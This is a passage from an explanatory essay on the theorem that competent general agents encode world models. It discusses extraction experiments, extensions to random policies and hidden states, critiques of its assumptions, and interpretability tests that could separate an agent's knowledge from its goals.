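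Other goals can reveal rare events at less depth. An agent choosing between the door opening once and a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row should pick the door if its probability of opening is 0.01 and the coin if that probability is zero. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) similarly uses comparisons with lotteries of known probability. These comparisons reveal the probability of an event, whereas a plain bet on the event reveals only whether it is more likely than not.

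### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must reach at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, knowing its policy doesn't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

A myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely it is. For example, if it pushes a door instead of knocking, we might infer that pushing works at least as often as knocking, but both could work almost always or almost never. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a world model only for goals that take several steps.

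### The extraction experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using simpler goals than those in the proof. The table gives the average error for some of the settings.

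| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents because they failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Testing at depths beyond 50 made little difference. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the table. So the remaining error probably comes from what the agents had learned, not from the extraction.

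These agents were model-based, but the extraction method could use only their choices. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model the researchers knew was there, but not that a model-free agent acquires one.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The proof needs this limit because an agent that knows nothing can succeed half the time by tossing a coin between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$", and this is always at least half as often as the best policy succeeds. The guarantee is also weaker for random policies. For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures, the largest possible error is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

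The extension also covers agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same and the agent therefore can't tell when it is at the door. An agent that moves at random will still push the door 25 times eventually, and it only has to decide beforehand which alternative is more likely.

This result depends on defining goals by true states, which an agent can reach without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails for goals defined by observations. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it can't reveal them. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

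For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 12 openings in 25 pushes" covers almost 17 million sequences of outcomes, whereas each simpler goal offers a choice between only two sequences. For example, the agent could choose between the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the door stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.34 and four times with probability 0.24. The agent therefore chooses the door staying shut when the run is three pushes long and the single opening when it is four, which places the probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

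### Many goals and objective mismatch

Under Theorem 1, good performance implies an accurate model. Objective mismatch concerns the converse, whether an accurate model leads to good performance, so the two don't conflict. They also differ in the range of goals the agent pursues.

A policy for a single reward can just list one action for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, this list takes about 46 bits. The dynamics of the same environment can have 1,900 independent probabilities, which 46 bits can't specify accurately. The delivery robot that forgets the colour of the walls is an example of an agent with a single reward.

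The proof uses separate goals to test each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 either-or goals for each combination, the agent has to handle 50,000 goals. This requirement fits Grimm and colleagues' result that only the true dynamics can match enough independent policies and value functions.

An agent that succeeds at many goals, as the theorem requires, might still have a model that does badly on a likelihood test. The theorem limits the absolute error in each probability, but even a small absolute error can make the likelihood very low. For example, the door test estimates any probability below 2.7% as zero, and a model that assigns zero probability to something that then happens has a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

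### Do real agents meet the assumptions?

Few agents are competent at every goal, even up to a fixed depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption of such competence and prove that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at all depths. Small shortcomings can compound over a long goal. If an agent's chance of success at each of 100 independent sub-goals is 99% of the best possible, its chance of completing them all is 37% of the best possible.

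Their proof covers only deterministic agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal, whereas Theorem 1 also applies to agents that remember the past. The proof doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth. But it means these agents can't maintain a fixed failure rate as the depth grows, and the theorem guarantees ever greater accuracy only if they do.

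Richens and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They point out that their proof needs only a small subset of the goals, and they deliberately tested agents that failed at some of them.

Lu and colleagues propose a local version of the theorem. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, its choices reveal the probability of that transition, even if its model of irrelevant dynamics is completely wrong. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks it against the range implied by the agent's choices. An overseer can therefore use it to confirm that an agent knows a transition's probability, but not to learn a probability the overseer doesn't already know. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives a related result, in which competence with a limited set of actions implies a model of only those actions.

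Nayebi relaxes the assumption differently, by limiting the average failure rate instead of the rate on each goal. The resulting upper bound on the average error includes a term that is larger than the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. With an average failure rate of 10%, deeper goals can't bring the bound below 0.10. This makes sense because an agent could do well on most transitions and know nothing about the rest.

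Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities don't answer every question about what would have happened under another action. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients, and a patient takes one and doesn't recover. The other medicine would have worked if the two cure different halves of the patients, but not if they cure the same half. The transition probabilities are identical in both cases, so an overseer investigating an accident may need more than a transition model.

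The assumption that the agent can always return to any state is also restrictive. The test requires the agent to repeat each transition many times, so it can't measure the chance that a robot falls down the stairs and breaks beyond repair. Theorem 1 therefore gives no guarantee about irreversible harm, which an overseer would particularly want a world model to predict.

### Encoding a model and having a separate one

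Even when all the assumptions hold, Theorem 1 shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. In principle, an agent could pass the tests with an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history. A tester could calculate every transition probability from the table, but no part of the table would predict the next state. Changing the action for one goal would leave the actions for all other goals unchanged. A network of realistic size probably couldn't store such a table and would have to share knowledge between goals, but the theorem doesn't establish how.

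Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they note that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need", which could suggest that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

The theorem's model also depends on the tester, who gives the agent different goals and compares its responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told their task. Such an agent sees only its own experience, so any information about its environment has to be in its memory.

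Nayebi shows that if an agent's tests fall into separate groups, its memory must preserve the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The same neurons could store all these distinctions, so the result doesn't imply a separate world model. Zhu describes how a single network can handle both prediction and action. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that in language-model agents, the parts of a world model are usually spread across prompts, weights, tools and the surrounding code, which makes them hard to inspect or update.

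The theorem applies equally to an agent that plans well with a pure world model and to a model-free agent trained on rewards for thousands of different goals. It therefore doesn't show that the agent learned its model without goals, and it isn't evidence for prediction losses over decision-aware ones.

Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because a general agent can't avoid learning the dynamics. The agent does have to learn them, but a designer may still prefer model-free training if the agent can do so without a separate model or a prediction loss.

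### Evidence from inside networks

Extracting a model from an agent's choices treats the agent as a black box. Interpretability researchers instead look for knowledge in the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues cite *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that planning can emerge without an explicit model.

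Studies of this type usually use a readout to find features such as the positions of pieces on a game board, then alter the network's activity and check whether the agent acts as if the board had changed. This tests whether the agent uses the information, which Theorem 1 can't do. However, a readout of the current board shows only that the network represents the present state. Evidence of planning shows more, because a plan depends on what actions will lead to. But planning in one game doesn't show that the agent has a model it could use for other goals.

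The two methods also make different mistakes. A readout trained on labelled examples may learn some of the dynamics from those examples, so it is unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or the readout. Extracting a model from the agent's choices requires no labels or access to the network's weights, but it can underestimate how well an agent knows the dynamics if the agent plans badly.

Richens and colleagues also warn that the alteration tests risk circular reasoning. In their view, requiring an agent to respond consistently to such changes amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model. The warning applies to studies that assume consistent responses, not to experiments that could also find an inconsistent response or none at all.

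### A test of separate knowledge and goals

A stronger test would change an agent's knowledge without changing its goals, and then do the reverse. Researchers could train a model-free agent on many goals, search its network for whatever represents the chance of opening the stiff door, and alter that part to raise the represented chance from 0.3 to 0.7.

If the knowledge is separate, the switch in the 25-push test should move from 7 to 18. The agent should also choose routes through the door more often when that helps, including for goals that the researchers didn't use to find the part. Its preferences between outcomes should stay the same. In the reverse test, altering the part that represents the goal should make the agent pursue a different outcome, but the extraction method should still give the same transition probabilities.

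If the agent works like a lookup table, raising the door's probability would change its behaviour for only some of the goals that involve the door. If its knowledge and goals are entangled, the same edit would also change which outcomes it pursues. Random changes of the same size elsewhere in the network would show how much disruption to expect from any edit of that size.

Researchers could also connect the part of the agent that seems to hold the dynamics to a new planner and give the planner a new goal. If the planner did about as well as it does with a separately trained world model, the agent's knowledge of the dynamics would be usable without its original goals. That part could still lack any dynamics that none of the original goals depended on.
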